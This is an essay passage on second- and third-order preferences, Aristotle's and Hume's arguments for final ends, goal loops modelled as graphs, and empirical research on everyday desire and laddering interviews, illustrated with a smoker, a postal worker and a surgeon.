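The meaning of this ranking isn't obvious, since John has both preferences and nobody is making him give one up. Stanovich explains the second version by saying that John's wish is weaker than his preference for smoking. But that description could also fit a man with only two levels of preference, who badly wants a cigarette, would mildly like to be rid of the craving, and has no opinion about that mild wish.

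Someone who blames her upbringing for her wish to quit would rather not have the wish, whatever its strength. *Free Agency* describes similar people without counting orders of preference. A man who was brought up to think divorce wicked may be averse to it even though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson would say that the man wants to avoid divorce but doesn't value avoiding it. The same description fits a smoker who feels guilty but sees nothing wrong with smoking. If we accept it, we can explain her unease about her guilt by her judgement that smoking isn't wrong, without giving her a third level of preference.

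### Repairing the boat at sea

Stanovich responds to the regress by proposing that no level of preference should be privileged as a person's true self. He complains that philosophers have tended to give the highest level she reaches this status. He borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which sailors have rotten planks in their boat. They would do best to bring it ashore and replace the planks while standing on firm ground, but if they can't reach the shore, they can still stand on some planks while they repair others.

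In the same way, the smoker might rely on her wish to quit when she criticises her craving. On another day, she might rely on her enjoyment of a cigarette with friends when she asks whether that wish is only guilt. Neither attitude always takes priority. Stanovich admits that the method can fail, because the sailors may be standing on a rotten plank. Someone's higher-order judgements can come from damaging ideas absorbed from other people, and Frankfurt's account doesn't rule this out.

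Watson had made a similar point in 1975. He wrote that a person can reject some of her ends and principles, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left from which to judge anything.

This seems the best available reply to the regress. The levels threatened to go on forever because each was supposed to get its authority from the one above. If being higher gives a level no authority, the smoker doesn't need endless levels. But accepting this reply means giving up much of what Frankfurt wanted. It leaves open which preference the smoker should hold fixed while revising the others, and two people who start with the same conflict could resolve it in opposite ways.

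### What studies of everyday desire measure

The largest body of evidence that seems relevant comes from experience sampling, in which researchers interrupt people at random moments and ask what they are feeling. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave people in and around Würzburg, Germany, electronic organisers that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants said whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they chose its type from a list, rated its strength, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

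The final sample had 205 people, who answered about 92% of the signals and described 7,827 desires. They reported a current desire half the times they answered. More than a quarter of the desires were for food and a tenth were for sleep. Tobacco accounted for 4.8%, or about 375 desires. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were university students and their average age was 25, so other groups might have quite different desires.

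Participants last rated how much each desire conflicted with one or more of their goals, on a scale from 0 to 4. Someone can give a high rating without having a second-order preference. One of Hofmann and colleagues' examples of conflict is wanting a nap during a tedious meeting. The sleepy person wants to sleep and also wants to stay awake. Both are first-order desires, and she can have them without wishing that she didn't want a nap.

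The results for different desires also suggest that the conflict score doesn't measure second-order preferences. A table accompanying *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) gives an average conflict score of 0.84 for eating and 1.69 for sleep. Participants tried to resist 44% of their desires to eat and 61% of their desires to sleep. When they tried to resist, they ate anyway 22% of the time and slept anyway 15% of the time. If the score measured second-order preferences, these people would be about twice as unhappy with their desire for sleep as with their desire for food. It is more likely that students wanted to sleep when they had lectures to attend or deadlines to meet.

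A first-order preference about the future explains these answers at least as well as a second-order one, just as it could for the person who resists cake. The same is true of resisting desires in general, which *Self-control in daily life*, citing Hofmann's work among others, says people do about 42% of the time. Self-control researchers still define their subject this way. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel et al. (2026) describe theories in which self-control problems arise when desires conflict with goals. Their example is a student who wants to go out with friends but needs to rest before an exam.

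*The Qwantify app dataset* (Wilson-Mendenhall, Condon and colleagues, 2022) describes an app that comes a little closer. Between 2016 and 2018, the app asked volunteers at random moments whether they wanted anything, and those who did could type what they wanted most in their own words. Of the 620 people who answered at least one alert, 241 completed 50. Other questions covered the strength of the desire, how they wanted to feel, and emotions such as guilt, but none asked whether they were glad to have the desire. The typed answers may include some second-order desires, such as "to stop craving sugar", but only if that was what the person wanted most at that moment. Nearly two-thirds of the 620 had some experience of meditation, and people who meditate may pay unusual attention to what they want.

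Either study would have been much more useful here if the device had followed each report of wanting a cigarette with the question "Do you wish you didn't want this?" That question is about a desire rather than about cigarettes. The answers would still be self-reports, though, and people may say what they think they ought to want.

### Commitments and wishes to change

Paying to restrict one's own future choices looks like stronger evidence, because it means giving something up. Suppose the smoker signs a commitment contract in which she deposits a month's cigarette money and forfeits it if a test six months later finds nicotine.

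We can explain her signature without a second-order preference. She wants not to be smoking in six months, she expects to give in before then, and the contract makes giving in more expensive. This explanation is only about whether she smokes, so the contract would also suit someone who didn't mind craving cigarettes for the rest of her life, as long as she never lit one. To get evidence about whether she wants to lose the craving, we could offer her a choice between the contract and the clinic's pill, making sure she expected to smoke equally little with either. If she would pay more for the pill, she has a second-order preference, though perhaps only an instrumental one.

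A man who sets his phone to lock after half an hour may only want his evenings back. That is a first-order preference about how he spends his time, and it fully explains the limit. He may instead hope that a few weeks of the lock will weaken his urge to check the phone, which would be a second-order preference. We could tell the two apart by asking whether he would keep the lock if he learned that it had no effect on the urge. He would keep it if he only wanted his evenings back, but he might not if he mainly wanted to lose the urge.

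Wishes to change one's personality are harder to explain away as first-order preferences. A shy woman who says she would like to be more outgoing may want to speak up in meetings, which is a first-order preference about her behaviour. She may also want to enjoy parties instead of dreading them. If she got that wish, she would probably prefer going out on some nights when she now prefers staying in, so the wish is very close to a second-order preference. If a questionnaire only asks whether she wants to be "more outgoing", researchers can't tell from her answer which she means.

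People may also like or dislike restricting themselves for reasons unrelated to the restriction itself. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, asked people about measures to improve their behaviour, such as higher penalties for early withdrawals from retirement savings. Respondents expected to feel better, and to benefit more overall, if participation was voluntary than if it was compulsory. Someone who pays for a contract against smoking may be paying partly for the pride of having signed it. That makes her payment a poor measure of how much she wants to quit, and an even poorer measure of how much she wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

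### A choice that would reveal a third-order preference

None of these designs measures third-order preferences. The following case uses imaginary pills to illustrate choices that could.

A smoker craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't. Her doctor tells her that nothing will ever remove the craving and that she will go on smoking ten a day, and she believes it. The doctor then offers her two pills. The grey pill takes away her distress about wanting to smoke but leaves her wish that she didn't want to. The blue pill takes away the wish, and the distress goes with it.

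| | Craving | Wish to be rid of the craving | Distress | Cigarettes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Grey pill | Yes | Yes | No | 10 |
| Blue pill | Yes | No | No | 10 |

Offering her only the blue pill would tell us little. She might take it just because she wants to feel better, which is a first-order preference about her own comfort. The choice between grey and blue tells us more, because her craving, comfort and smoking are the same either way, and the only difference is whether she still has the second-order preference.

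If she has no third-order preference, she should be indifferent between the pills, and a small payment should get her to take either one. If she would pay extra for the grey one, she prefers to keep wishing she didn't want to smoke. This third-order preference ratifies the wish, to use Stanovich's word. If she would pay extra for the blue one, she wants to be rid of the wish, like the smoker who has decided the wish is only guilt.

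The doctor's promise that no cure will ever come is essential. If the smoker thought one might arrive next year, she could choose the grey pill to make sure she would still want the cure, and her second-order preference would be enough to explain the choice. Real smokers would probably have some hope of a cure whatever their doctors said, so an actual experiment would have trouble ruling out this explanation.

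It would also have to deal with how making the choice feels. Bernheim and colleagues discuss an imaginary woman, Norma, who must divide money between herself and a friend. She wants all of it and would be delighted if someone else gave it to her, but she would feel guilty about taking it, so she always splits it equally. Asking whether she would like to hand the decision to someone who will give her everything doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for that too. Similarly, a smoker might take the grey pill because choosing the blue one would feel like giving up, even though she would be relieved to wake up and find the wish gone.

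Bernheim and colleagues tested the general point with real choices about dividing money. Participants expected to be better off with a given division if a computer picked it without showing them the alternative than if they picked it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. We could ask the smoker how she would feel if a nurse gave her the blue pill without offering her a choice, and compare her answer with her actual choice. If she chose grey but would welcome blue from the nurse, her choice is better evidence of her guilt over choosing than of which wishes she would like to have.

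## Whether goals must end in something wanted for its own sake

If a friend asks the postal worker what she wants her wages for, and then asks the same about each answer, she may reach something she wants for its own sake, repeat an earlier answer, or keep giving new answers forever. Aristotle and Hume both argued that the questions have to stop at a final goal, which philosophers usually call a final "end".

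### Aristotle and Hume

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, considers what would follow if people chose everything for the sake of something else. The process would go on to infinity, he writes, "so that our desire would be empty and vain". With an unstated premise added, the argument runs:

1. Suppose a person chose everything for the sake of something else.
2. Then her chains of goals would go on to infinity.
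3. If they did, her desire would be empty and vain.
4. Her desire is not empty and vain.
5. So she does not choose everything for the sake of something else.

The third line relies on the idea that an instrumental goal gets its whole point from what it leads to. If the wages are only for the rent, the rent only for something else, and so on without end, nothing on the list gives the rest a point. The fourth line is the premise Aristotle leaves out. According to *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005), the philosopher Michael Wedin thought it implausible except perhaps to people already versed in virtue.

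The conclusion is only that she chooses at least one thing for no further purpose. To show that every chain of purposes ends, someone has to repeat the argument for each chain and claim that an endless one would be pointless even if her other chains ended.

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, argued that people's reasons for acting end in something they want for its own sake. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs health to work, and that he works for money, which he wants for pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. A biologist could explain why the man hates pain, but she would be describing the cause of his aversion,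 not something further that he wants.

Hume was arguing against the view that reason alone is the source of morality. He thought reason could show people how to get things, but that only sentiment could make their final goal attractive. The man's failure to give a further reason is weaker evidence of a final goal than Hume suggests, because he may have had reasons he couldn't put into words. Interviews that trace people's goals have the same problem.

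### One ending or many

Even if all chains of goals end, they may end in different places. Hume's man stops at avoiding pain in one conversation and at pleasure in another, and Hume goes on to say that virtue is desirable on its own account too. Aristotle seems to want a single "chief good", and many readers have accused him of confusing two claims:

- For every goal, there is some final goal that it serves.
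- There is some final goal that every goal serves.

Even if every chain of goals ends in something wanted for its own sake, the chains need not all end in the same thing. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* (2020) repeats the common comparison that all roads end somewhere, but there need not be one place where they all end. The smoker might want her wages for the sake of her health and her cigarettes for the sake of enjoyment, without wanting either health or enjoyment for the sake of the other.

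Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake. Vranas counts Elizabeth Anscombe among those who think he did. In *Intention* (1957), she criticised the proof of a final end but still held that some chains of reasons must occur if anyone acts intentionally at all. Vranas, following Wedin, reads Aristotle as supposing separately that all our other goals serve one particular goal and that some goal serves nothing further. If both are true, the goal that serves nothing further must be the one all the others serve, since any other goal would serve that one. This inference is valid and yields exactly one chief good.

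But the argument now depends mostly on the first supposition, which needs its own defence. Aristotle's evidence is that crafts form a hierarchy. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and strategy serves politics. A city might organise its crafts this way, but it is much less obvious that a person's private wants form a similar hierarchy. Aristotle later allows that there may be several final ends, and *The Alleged Fallacy* interprets him as describing separate trees of goals, each with its own top. The regress argument gives no reason to think there is one tree rather than several.

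### Goals as a graph

We can draw each of a person's goals as a dot, with an arrow from X to Y if she wants X for the sake of Y, and a star on any goal she wants for its own sake. A dot with no arrow leaving it is an end point, and it gets a star because she wants it but not for the sake of anything else. A starred goal can also have arrows leaving it. For example, the smoker wants her health both for its own sake and for the sake of her job, so her health has a star and an arrow to her job.

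Suppose she has n goals, and each has an arrow to some other goal. Then some of her goals form a loop. To prove it, start at any goal and keep following arrows, which you can always do because every goal has an arrow leaving it. After n steps you have listed n + 1 goals, including the first. She has only n goals, so at least one is on the list twice, and the arrows you followed between its two appearances form a loop.

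The proof doesn't show that all her goals belong to loops, since some may only lead into one. It does show that if she has finitely many goals and no loops, a walk from any goal must stop at an end point. So a chain that never reaches an end point must either enter a loop or run through infinitely many goals.

In his second line, Aristotle overlooks loops. Vranas points out that someone could pursue a for the sake of b, b for the sake of c, and c for the sake of a. She would then choose everything for the sake of something else, yet have only three goals. He calls the mistake subtle and thinks some commentators missed it, arguably including Thomas Aquinas.

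Two further assumptions would together rule out loops. The first is that if someone wants a for the sake of b and b for the sake of c, she also wants a for the sake of c. The second is that if she wants a for the sake of c, she can't also want c for the sake of a. Vranas notes that Aristotle states neither. The philosopher Richard Kraut defends the second on Aristotle's behalf, arguing that an end must be more desirable than the means to it. But if the end only has to be at least as desirable, as Vranas prefers to read Aristotle, two goals can serve each other. Ordinary life seems to contain such pairs. People exercise to sleep better, and want to sleep well so that they have the energy to exercise.

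Endless chains of goals are harder to find because nobody can list infinitely many, but a person could follow a rule that generates them. A man might stay alive each day only so that he is alive the next. This is probably the best example of the kind of desire Aristotle thought empty.

### Could a loop motivate anyone?

Suppose the postal worker wants to be healthy so that she can work. She wants to work because most of her friends are colleagues, and she wants friends because they get her out walking, which keeps her healthy:

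health → work → friendship → health

To see whether this gives her a reason to do anything, suppose a goal's value to her is whatever value it has for its own sake plus half the value of the goal it supports. The half is arbitrary, but it reflects the fact that one goal doesn't guarantee the next. Writing H, W and F for the total values of health, work and friendship, and h, w and f for the values they have for their own sake, we get

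H = h + W/2
W = w + F/2
F = f + H/2.

If she wants none of the three for its own sake, then h, w and f are all 0. H is half of W, W is half of F, and F is half of H, so H is an eighth of itself and must be 0, as must the other two. Now suppose she also likes her friends for themselves, and f is 7. Then F = 8, W = 4 and H = 2. Friendship is worth 8 instead of 7 because it also helps sustain itself through her health and her job.

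If each goal passed on all its value instead of half, and she wanted none of them for its own sake, the equations would only require the three numbers to be equal. They could all be 100 or all be 0. Whatever the fraction, passing value around a loop can't explain why the goals have any value.

Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, as Vranas quotes them, make a similar objection in words. Someone whose goals form a loop could get everything she desires, but since she wants none of it for its own sake, she gains "nothing I really want". Vranas replies that she may also want one or more members of the loop for their own sake. He is right. For example, the case with f = 7 has a final goal but no end point, because friendship has both a star and an arrow leading out. So the dispute over loops is about whether some goal has a star, which we can't determine from the shape of the graph.

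A person could stay busy pursuing a loop of goals, none of which she wants for its own sake. Suppose a postal worker wants her job for the sake of her friendships, her friendships for the sake of her health, and her health for the sake of her job. Each reason is sensible, and she may never notice that together they form a loop. Adding dates turns the loop into a long chain of different goals. Her health this winter supports her work in spring, which supports her friendships in summer, which support her health next winter. Because she will die one day, the chain has a last goal, which she can't want for the sake of anything further. If she doesn't want it for its own sake either, she has no reason to want it, and therefore no reason to want the goal before it, and so on back to today. This is true even if she doesn't know when the chain will end, because it contains nothing she wants for its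 own sake at any date.

Aristotle suggests that we can test whether people want a goal for its own sake by asking whether they would still choose it if nothing resulted from it. He says they would still choose honour, pleasure and virtue. We could ask the postal worker whether she would still want her friends if they did nothing for her health. Henry Richardson (1992) thinks such hypothetical cases show how an end guides a person's actions, more than where its value comes from.

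The test has to remove the benefits of a goal without adding new costs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He would not save his sister's life if doing so would make a black hole swallow the Earth, but that doesn't mean he wants her to live only as a means to something else.

Yudkowsky also describes a simple decision system in which final and instrumental goals can't be confused. The system assigns utilities only to outcomes, such as 1 if a sick sister recovers from pneumonia and 0 if she dies. It separately assigns her a 0.9 chance of recovery with penicillin and 0.3 without. Penicillin has no utility of its own, so if the system came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, it would stop giving her the drug, but its utilities would stay the same. Chains of goals end in this system because its designer chooses which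 outcomes get utilities. Yudkowsky doubts that human brains keep the two kinds of goal so separate, so the example doesn't show that people's goals also end this way.

### Causes and parts

So far the arrows have stood for two different relations. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, imagines wanting to run two miles. He might run to be healthy, in which case running causes something separate that comes later. He might also run because he wants some aerobic exercise, in which case running is the exercise, or at least one form of it, rather than a cause of it. Philosophers call this second kind of means a constitutive means.

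Causal and constitutive means become pointless in different ways. If a pill could keep Schmidtz equally healthy, he would have no reason to run for his health. But no pill could exercise for him, though he could get his exercise by riding a stationary bicycle instead of running. Constitutive means also can't form a loop by themselves. If an evening with friends is part of a good week, and the week is part of a good life, the life can't be part of the evening. So every loop needs at least one causal link, like the one from friendship to health.

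This distinction helps with a puzzle in Aristotle, who says that people choose pleasure and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of happiness (*eudaimonia*), by which he means living well. If happiness were a separate feeling that virtue produced, it would be hard to see why people would also want virtue for itself. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, replies that happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves. A person can want a friendship both for its own sake and as part of living well.

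One easy way to get a single chief good is to treat happiness as what W. F. R. Hardie, in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965), calls an "inclusive end", roughly a plan for achieving a person's most important aims as fully as possible. All her chains of goals can then end in happiness, because it contains all her final goals. But a chief good defined this way is less informative. A smoker who knows that calm and healthy lungs both belong to a good life can't work out from that alone how much of one to give up for the other. Having final goals also doesn't guarantee that any utility function describes how she trades them off.

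### Choosing and revising final goals

Hume's picture suggests that a person's final goals are given, and that reasoning can only find means to them. The American pragmatist John Dewey rejected this in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), arguing that ends and means form a continuum. Anything a person achieves becomes a condition of what she does next, and what it takes to reach an end affects whether the end is worth having. Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale of people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Their mistake is to value the pork without considering the houses they destroy to get it.

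A defender of final goals can accept the moral of the story. The villagers shouldn't burn their houses to cook pork, because they also want houses for shelter or comfort, which may themselves be final goals. Dewey's stronger point is that people often don't know what they want until they have worked out what getting it would involve, so it is misleading to imagine them starting with a finished list of goals.

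Schmidtz tries to show that a person can choose even a final goal for a reason. As a teenager, Kate doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She chooses surgery, and in time comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another goal. If surgery were only a way to gain prestige, it would become pointless once she stopped caring about prestige. But she chose surgery in order to settle on a career, and although that goal ended once she achieved it, she still pursues surgery because she loves it.

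Schmidtz then connects several such steps into a circle:

- Kate chooses a career in surgery in order to settle on a career.
- She wants to settle on a career as one way of finding something to live for.
- Finding something to live for strengthens her will to survive.
- Surviving allows her to pursue surgery.

Survival begins as a biological instinct but comes to have a purpose as well. Schmidtz compares the instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind. He concludes that no goal in the circle has to be taken as given. He claims only that someone's goals could develop this way, not that everyone's do.

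This loop can still motivate Kate because one of its arrows has a different meaning from the others. The arrow from surgery to settling on a career describes why she chose surgery, not why she wants it now. If we keep only the arrows that show why she wants things now, surgery has a star and needs no arrow leading out. Schmidtz therefore challenges Hume's claim that reason can't account for final goals, but not the claim that final goals exist. He claims only to have shown that final ends can be rational as choices, not as ends.

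Another problem is that Kate may keep searching for something to live for after she becomes a surgeon. If she does, perhaps she pursues surgery only as part of that search. Schmidtz replies that a person can eventually have enough to live for, and should then turn down even a worthwhile new project. This helps with people who have enough to live for, but for those still searching, we would still have to ask whether they would continue their present work if they found something else to live for.

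In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a book on final ends, Henry Richardson (1994) argued that people can determine their ends rationally. One method is to make a vague end more specific in the way that best fits all of a person's other ends. Suppose the smoker wants to be healthy for its own sake. That could mean living as long as possible, or it could mean having the breath for the stairs and a walk with friends. Both are more exact accounts of what she wants when she wants health, rather than means to it. If she cares a lot about her friends and little about reaching a hundred, the second fits her other ends better.

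Specifying a goal therefore differs from finding a cause of it and from choosing it from nothing. But the smoker has to hold something fixed while she revises the rest, as with the planks of Neurath's boat, and she may not be able to tell from fit alone whether to hold fixed her feelings about friendship or her idea of health.

A defender of the classical view can accept nearly all of this. To want something for its own sake is to want it now without needing it for anything else. The person may later stop wanting it, she may have had a reason for coming to want it, and it may be open to criticism. Kate's love of surgery is a final goal today even if she chose it for a reason and will give it up at fifty. Harry Frankfurt, whom Schmidtz quotes, similarly thinks that nobody can ask how to live unless she already cares about some things, but that these need not be unalterable.

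This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks revision does away with final goals. But it defends less than people often mean by someone's "terminal values". A person's final goal at a given moment may be as vague as the teenage Kate's wish for something to live for. And a person may have some final goal at every moment without having the same one throughout. Inferring a single lasting goal from this would repeat the mistake about roads. Kate could love surgery for its own sake at thirty and her garden for its own sake at seventy, with no final goal that lasted from one age to the other.

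## How people's goals are connected in practice

Since the 1980s, market researchers have asked people what they want things for, to learn how to sell products such as beef, ski holidays and airline tickets. They follow chains of goals much as the postal worker's friend did, so their interviews give some evidence of how real people's goals are connected. Psychologists have since tested the same connections with questionnaires and experiments.

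### Laddering interviews

Researchers call this interviewing technique laddering, and *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes its standard form. The interviewer might name three brands of wine cooler, a sweetened wine drink, and ask a respondent how two are alike but different from the third. If he says that two come in smaller bottles, she asks which size he prefers and why that is important to him. She then asks why his answer is important, and continues until he has nothing to add. An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes, and about three-quarters of respondents produce two or three chains of answers, or "ladders".

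In a study of salty snacks, one woman said she liked flavoured chips for their strong taste, which led her to eat less. Eating less kept her from getting fat, so she had a better figure, which gave her self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman sort such answers into product attributes, consequences of using the product and personal values.

The analyst then groups similar answers from different people, counts how often one group leads to another, and maps the links that enough people mentioned as arrows. Reynolds and Gutman's example map has accomplishment, family life, belonging and self-esteem at the top. It is based on 67 hypothetical wine-cooler drinkers, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence of what people want.

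Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, collected answers from 51 marketing students at an American university. Each student wrote down up to four reasons for wanting to lose weight. For each reason, they wrote why it was important, and then why that second answer was important. The researchers sorted the 342 answers into 12 kinds of goal.

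To see which goals were mostly ends, they divided the number of links arriving at a goal by the number arriving or leaving. A score of 1 would mean that the goal never led to another. They also calculated what share of all the links involved each goal. Eight of the 12 goals scored as follows:

| Goal | Links arriving, as a share of the goal's own links | Share of all links that involve the goal |
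|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Looking good for oneself | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Being attractive to others | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Self-esteem | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Confidence | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Achievement | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Long life | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Happiness | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Happiness and long life ranked highest as ends, though happiness was a means to something else in about one in nine of its links. Self-esteem was connected to more of the other answers, but it was a means about as often as an end. Health scored as a means, perhaps only because the questions began with losing weight. Health is an obvious first reason to lose weight, and a first reason that leads to a second is always counted as a means to it.

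The students also rated how much losing weight mattered to them. The goals they mentioned accounted for 27% of the variation in these ratings, and the links between goals accounted for 38%. Adding the links improved a prediction based on the goals, but not the other way round. Links could plausibly matter in this way, since two students can mention the same goals and connect them differently. However, the analysis selected the four most predictive of the 49 links mentioned by a sample of about 50 students, and links chosen that way may predict less well in a new sample.

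### Where the questions stop

Every ladder has a top because the questions stop at some point. In the weight-loss study, the students had only three boxes for their goals. Their ladders averaged 2.3 goals, so at least a quarter of the students must have filled all three. With another box, some of those students might have given a fourth goal or gone back to their first.

An interview respondent can also run out of answers. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, describe a study of 31 Ugandan banana farmers in which interviewers kept asking until the farmer "reached a dead end". A farmer may reach a dead end because he has named something he wants for its own sake, because he doesn't know why he wants it, or because he is tired of the question.

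Missing links are just as hard to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who both say that using less pesticide saves money, but only one adds that it is better for health. The other group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can harm them, or may be organic farmers who never think about pesticides.

Interviewers can also get people to name goals beyond one that seemed final. In one of Reynolds and Gutman's interviews, a man says he likes a satisfying drink after work, and when asked why, he replies, "I just enjoy it." Hume would probably have stopped asking there. The interviewer asks what he would drink if he had no wine coolers. He says he would drink light beer, but he finds it hard to stop drinking it and falls asleep before he can talk to his wife. His finished ladder ends in a good family life and doesn't mention enjoyment.

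The man may well want both to enjoy his drink and to talk to his wife. His wish to talk to her explains why he prefers a wine cooler to beer, but it doesn't show that he enjoys the drink for her sake. Reynolds and Gutman assume that products matter to people because of their personal values, so their interviewer treats his enjoyment as an obstacle to get around. To learn whether he wants the enjoyment for its own sake, she would also have to ask, in a question like Aristotle's, whether he would still want it if nothing came of it.

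### Links that run both ways

Pieters and colleagues also removed some loops from the weight-loss data before analysing it. If a student returned to a goal after naming one other, they deleted the repeated answer, so "confidence, achievement, confidence" would have become "confidence, achievement". A longer loop through self-esteem, confidence and achievement still appeared in their combined map. The map joins links from different people's ladders, so any one student may not have had that loop.

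Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, tested the direction of the links more carefully. They first interviewed 20 Dutch students about what they wanted from an employer and chose 11 common goals from the answers, such as feeling fine, personal development and getting far in a career. They then sent a thousand students a questionnaire that asked about each pair of goals in both directions, at separate points. A student could therefore say that personal development leads to feeling fine and also that feeling fine leads to personal development. Of the 146 students who replied, 136 completed these questions.

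For each student, the researchers estimated a number ρ that measures how much more likely she is to accept a link if she also accepts its reverse:

e^ρ = (odds that she accepts A → B if she accepts B → A) ÷ (odds that she accepts A → B if she rejects B → A)

The estimate of ρ controls for how many links a student accepts overall and how often she treats each goal as a means or an end. If ρ is 0, accepting a link in one direction makes no difference to accepting it in the other. If most links ran one way only, ρ should be negative. The average was 1.20, which means that accepting one direction makes the odds of accepting the other about 3.3 times as high. Among the students for whom ρ could be calculated, it was positive for 56% and negative for 36%. A second study, of 146 employees at a software company, also found a tendency towards two-way links.

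The results are good evidence against assuming that goals form a tidy hierarchy. In a later version of the paper, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), the same researchers concluded that laddering studies need to test that assumption. The results are weaker evidence that people want goals for the sake of each other. A student can believe that feeling fine helps her develop without wanting to feel fine for that reason. Other students may have ticked any two goals that seemed related. Fifteen students accepted both directions for an average of 47 of the 55 pairs, and the researchers left them out of the significance test.

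The students also rated how important each goal was to them. A goal's importance was almost uncorrelated with its height on the map drawn from the interviews (−0.09), but strongly correlated with the number of links it had (0.74). These figures are rough because there were only 11 goals, but they suggest that the last answer in a ladder need not be the one the person cares about most. Van Rekom and Wierenga propose that after an interviewer reaches a respondent's most central goal, further questions may lead away from it.

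### One means, several goals

A ladder usually records one reason at a time, but people often do things for several reasons at once. *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) makes this central to its cognitive approach to motivation, which treats goals and means as ideas linked in a person's mind. The project's web page, *Goal Systems*, describes how thoughts about some goals and means bring others to mind, so that someone busy with one task finds herself checking her e-mail.

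In the graph from the previous section, a means that serves several goals has several arrows leaving it, which psychologists call multifinality. A goal that a person can reach by several means has several arrows arriving, which they call equifinality. Suppose a smoker can spend her break in four ways, and she wants to feel calm, see her friends and protect her lungs:

| | Calm | Friends | Lungs |
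|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking with friends | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chewing gum alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drinking tea alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Walking with friends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If she is thinking only about calm, any of the four options will work. If she also wants company, two are left, and if she also considers her lungs, only the walk is left. As long as she requires an option to serve all her goals, each additional goal can remove options but can't add any.

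*The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which having several goals in mind reduced the set of means people would use for the main one. *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, predicts that people's preferences among means will become unstable as a result. The smoker might chew gum on one break and go for a walk on the next because a colleague has reminded her of her friends. Her preference between the two would have changed without her final goals necessarily changing.

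People may not notice all the goals that influence them. *Multifinality in Implicit Choice* (Chun, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments testing whether people who choose something to serve a stated goal also favour options that serve goals nobody has mentioned. If they do, a respondent in a laddering interview who gives a good reason for a choice may still be leaving out part of the explanation.

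Goal-systems theory doesn't require all of a person's goals to serve a single final goal. The smoker's walk serves her goals of calm, friendship and health, so she can choose it without deciding which she wants most. The choice becomes difficult when no available option serves all three.

### Lists of basic goals

If different people's ladders kept ending in the same few goals, it would make sense to look for a short list of basic human goals. In 2001, the psychologists Ada Chulef, Stephen Read and David Walsh published one of the better-known attempts to organise such a list. They collected a large set of goals from earlier research, asked people to group the ones that seemed to belong together, and built a hierarchy from the groupings.

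Unlike a ladder, a hierarchy of this sort can group goals even if none is a means to another. People might put "being a good parent" and "having a happy marriage" together because both concern family. "Family" would then be a heading, like "fruit" above apples and pears. Someone who wants to be a good parent need not want it for the sake of a more general goal called family.

Lists of goals made in different ways overlap. Self-esteem comes up in both the snack interview and the weight-loss study, and feeling fine ranked highest in the study of future employers. Achievement appears among the weight-loss goals and on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used list of basic values. But Schwartz's list also includes tradition and power, and none of the 12 kinds of weight-loss goal resembles either. Few people diet for the sake of tradition, so the students might care about it without mentioning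 it.

The length of a list also depends on how finely researchers divide people's answers. In the weight-loss study, the researchers chose the 12 categories after consulting earlier work and reading the first few questionnaires. They counted looking good for oneself and being attractive to others as separate goals, but someone else could have merged them. Kilwinger and van Dam found that merging answers into broader categories both added and removed information, so no level of detail is neutral. The overlap suggests that many people want to feel well, think well of themselves and get on with others, but it doesn't show that human goals reduce to a fixed number of basic ones.

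### How a means becomes an end

A postal worker might take her job for the wages, come to enjoy the morning walk, and keep walking the same streets after she retires. The American psychologist Gordon Allport called this "functional autonomy" in the 1930s. He thought an adult's motives could grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them.

The walk is only an example of functional autonomy if it no longer serves another goal. The retired postal worker might walk for her health or to see her old customers, so one purpose would have replaced another. She might also walk out of habit and hardly want to. Allport named a pattern that most people recognise, but naming it doesn't explain how the change happens.

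Research on addiction offers one explanation. *The Addict in Us all* (Dill and Holton, 2014) draws on a distinction by the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge between "wanting" something and "liking" it. In rats, experimenters can judge liking from facial movements and wanting from how hard the animal will work. Rats with artificially raised levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, work harder for things that give them no pleasure, while rats with lowered levels fail to work for things they enjoy.

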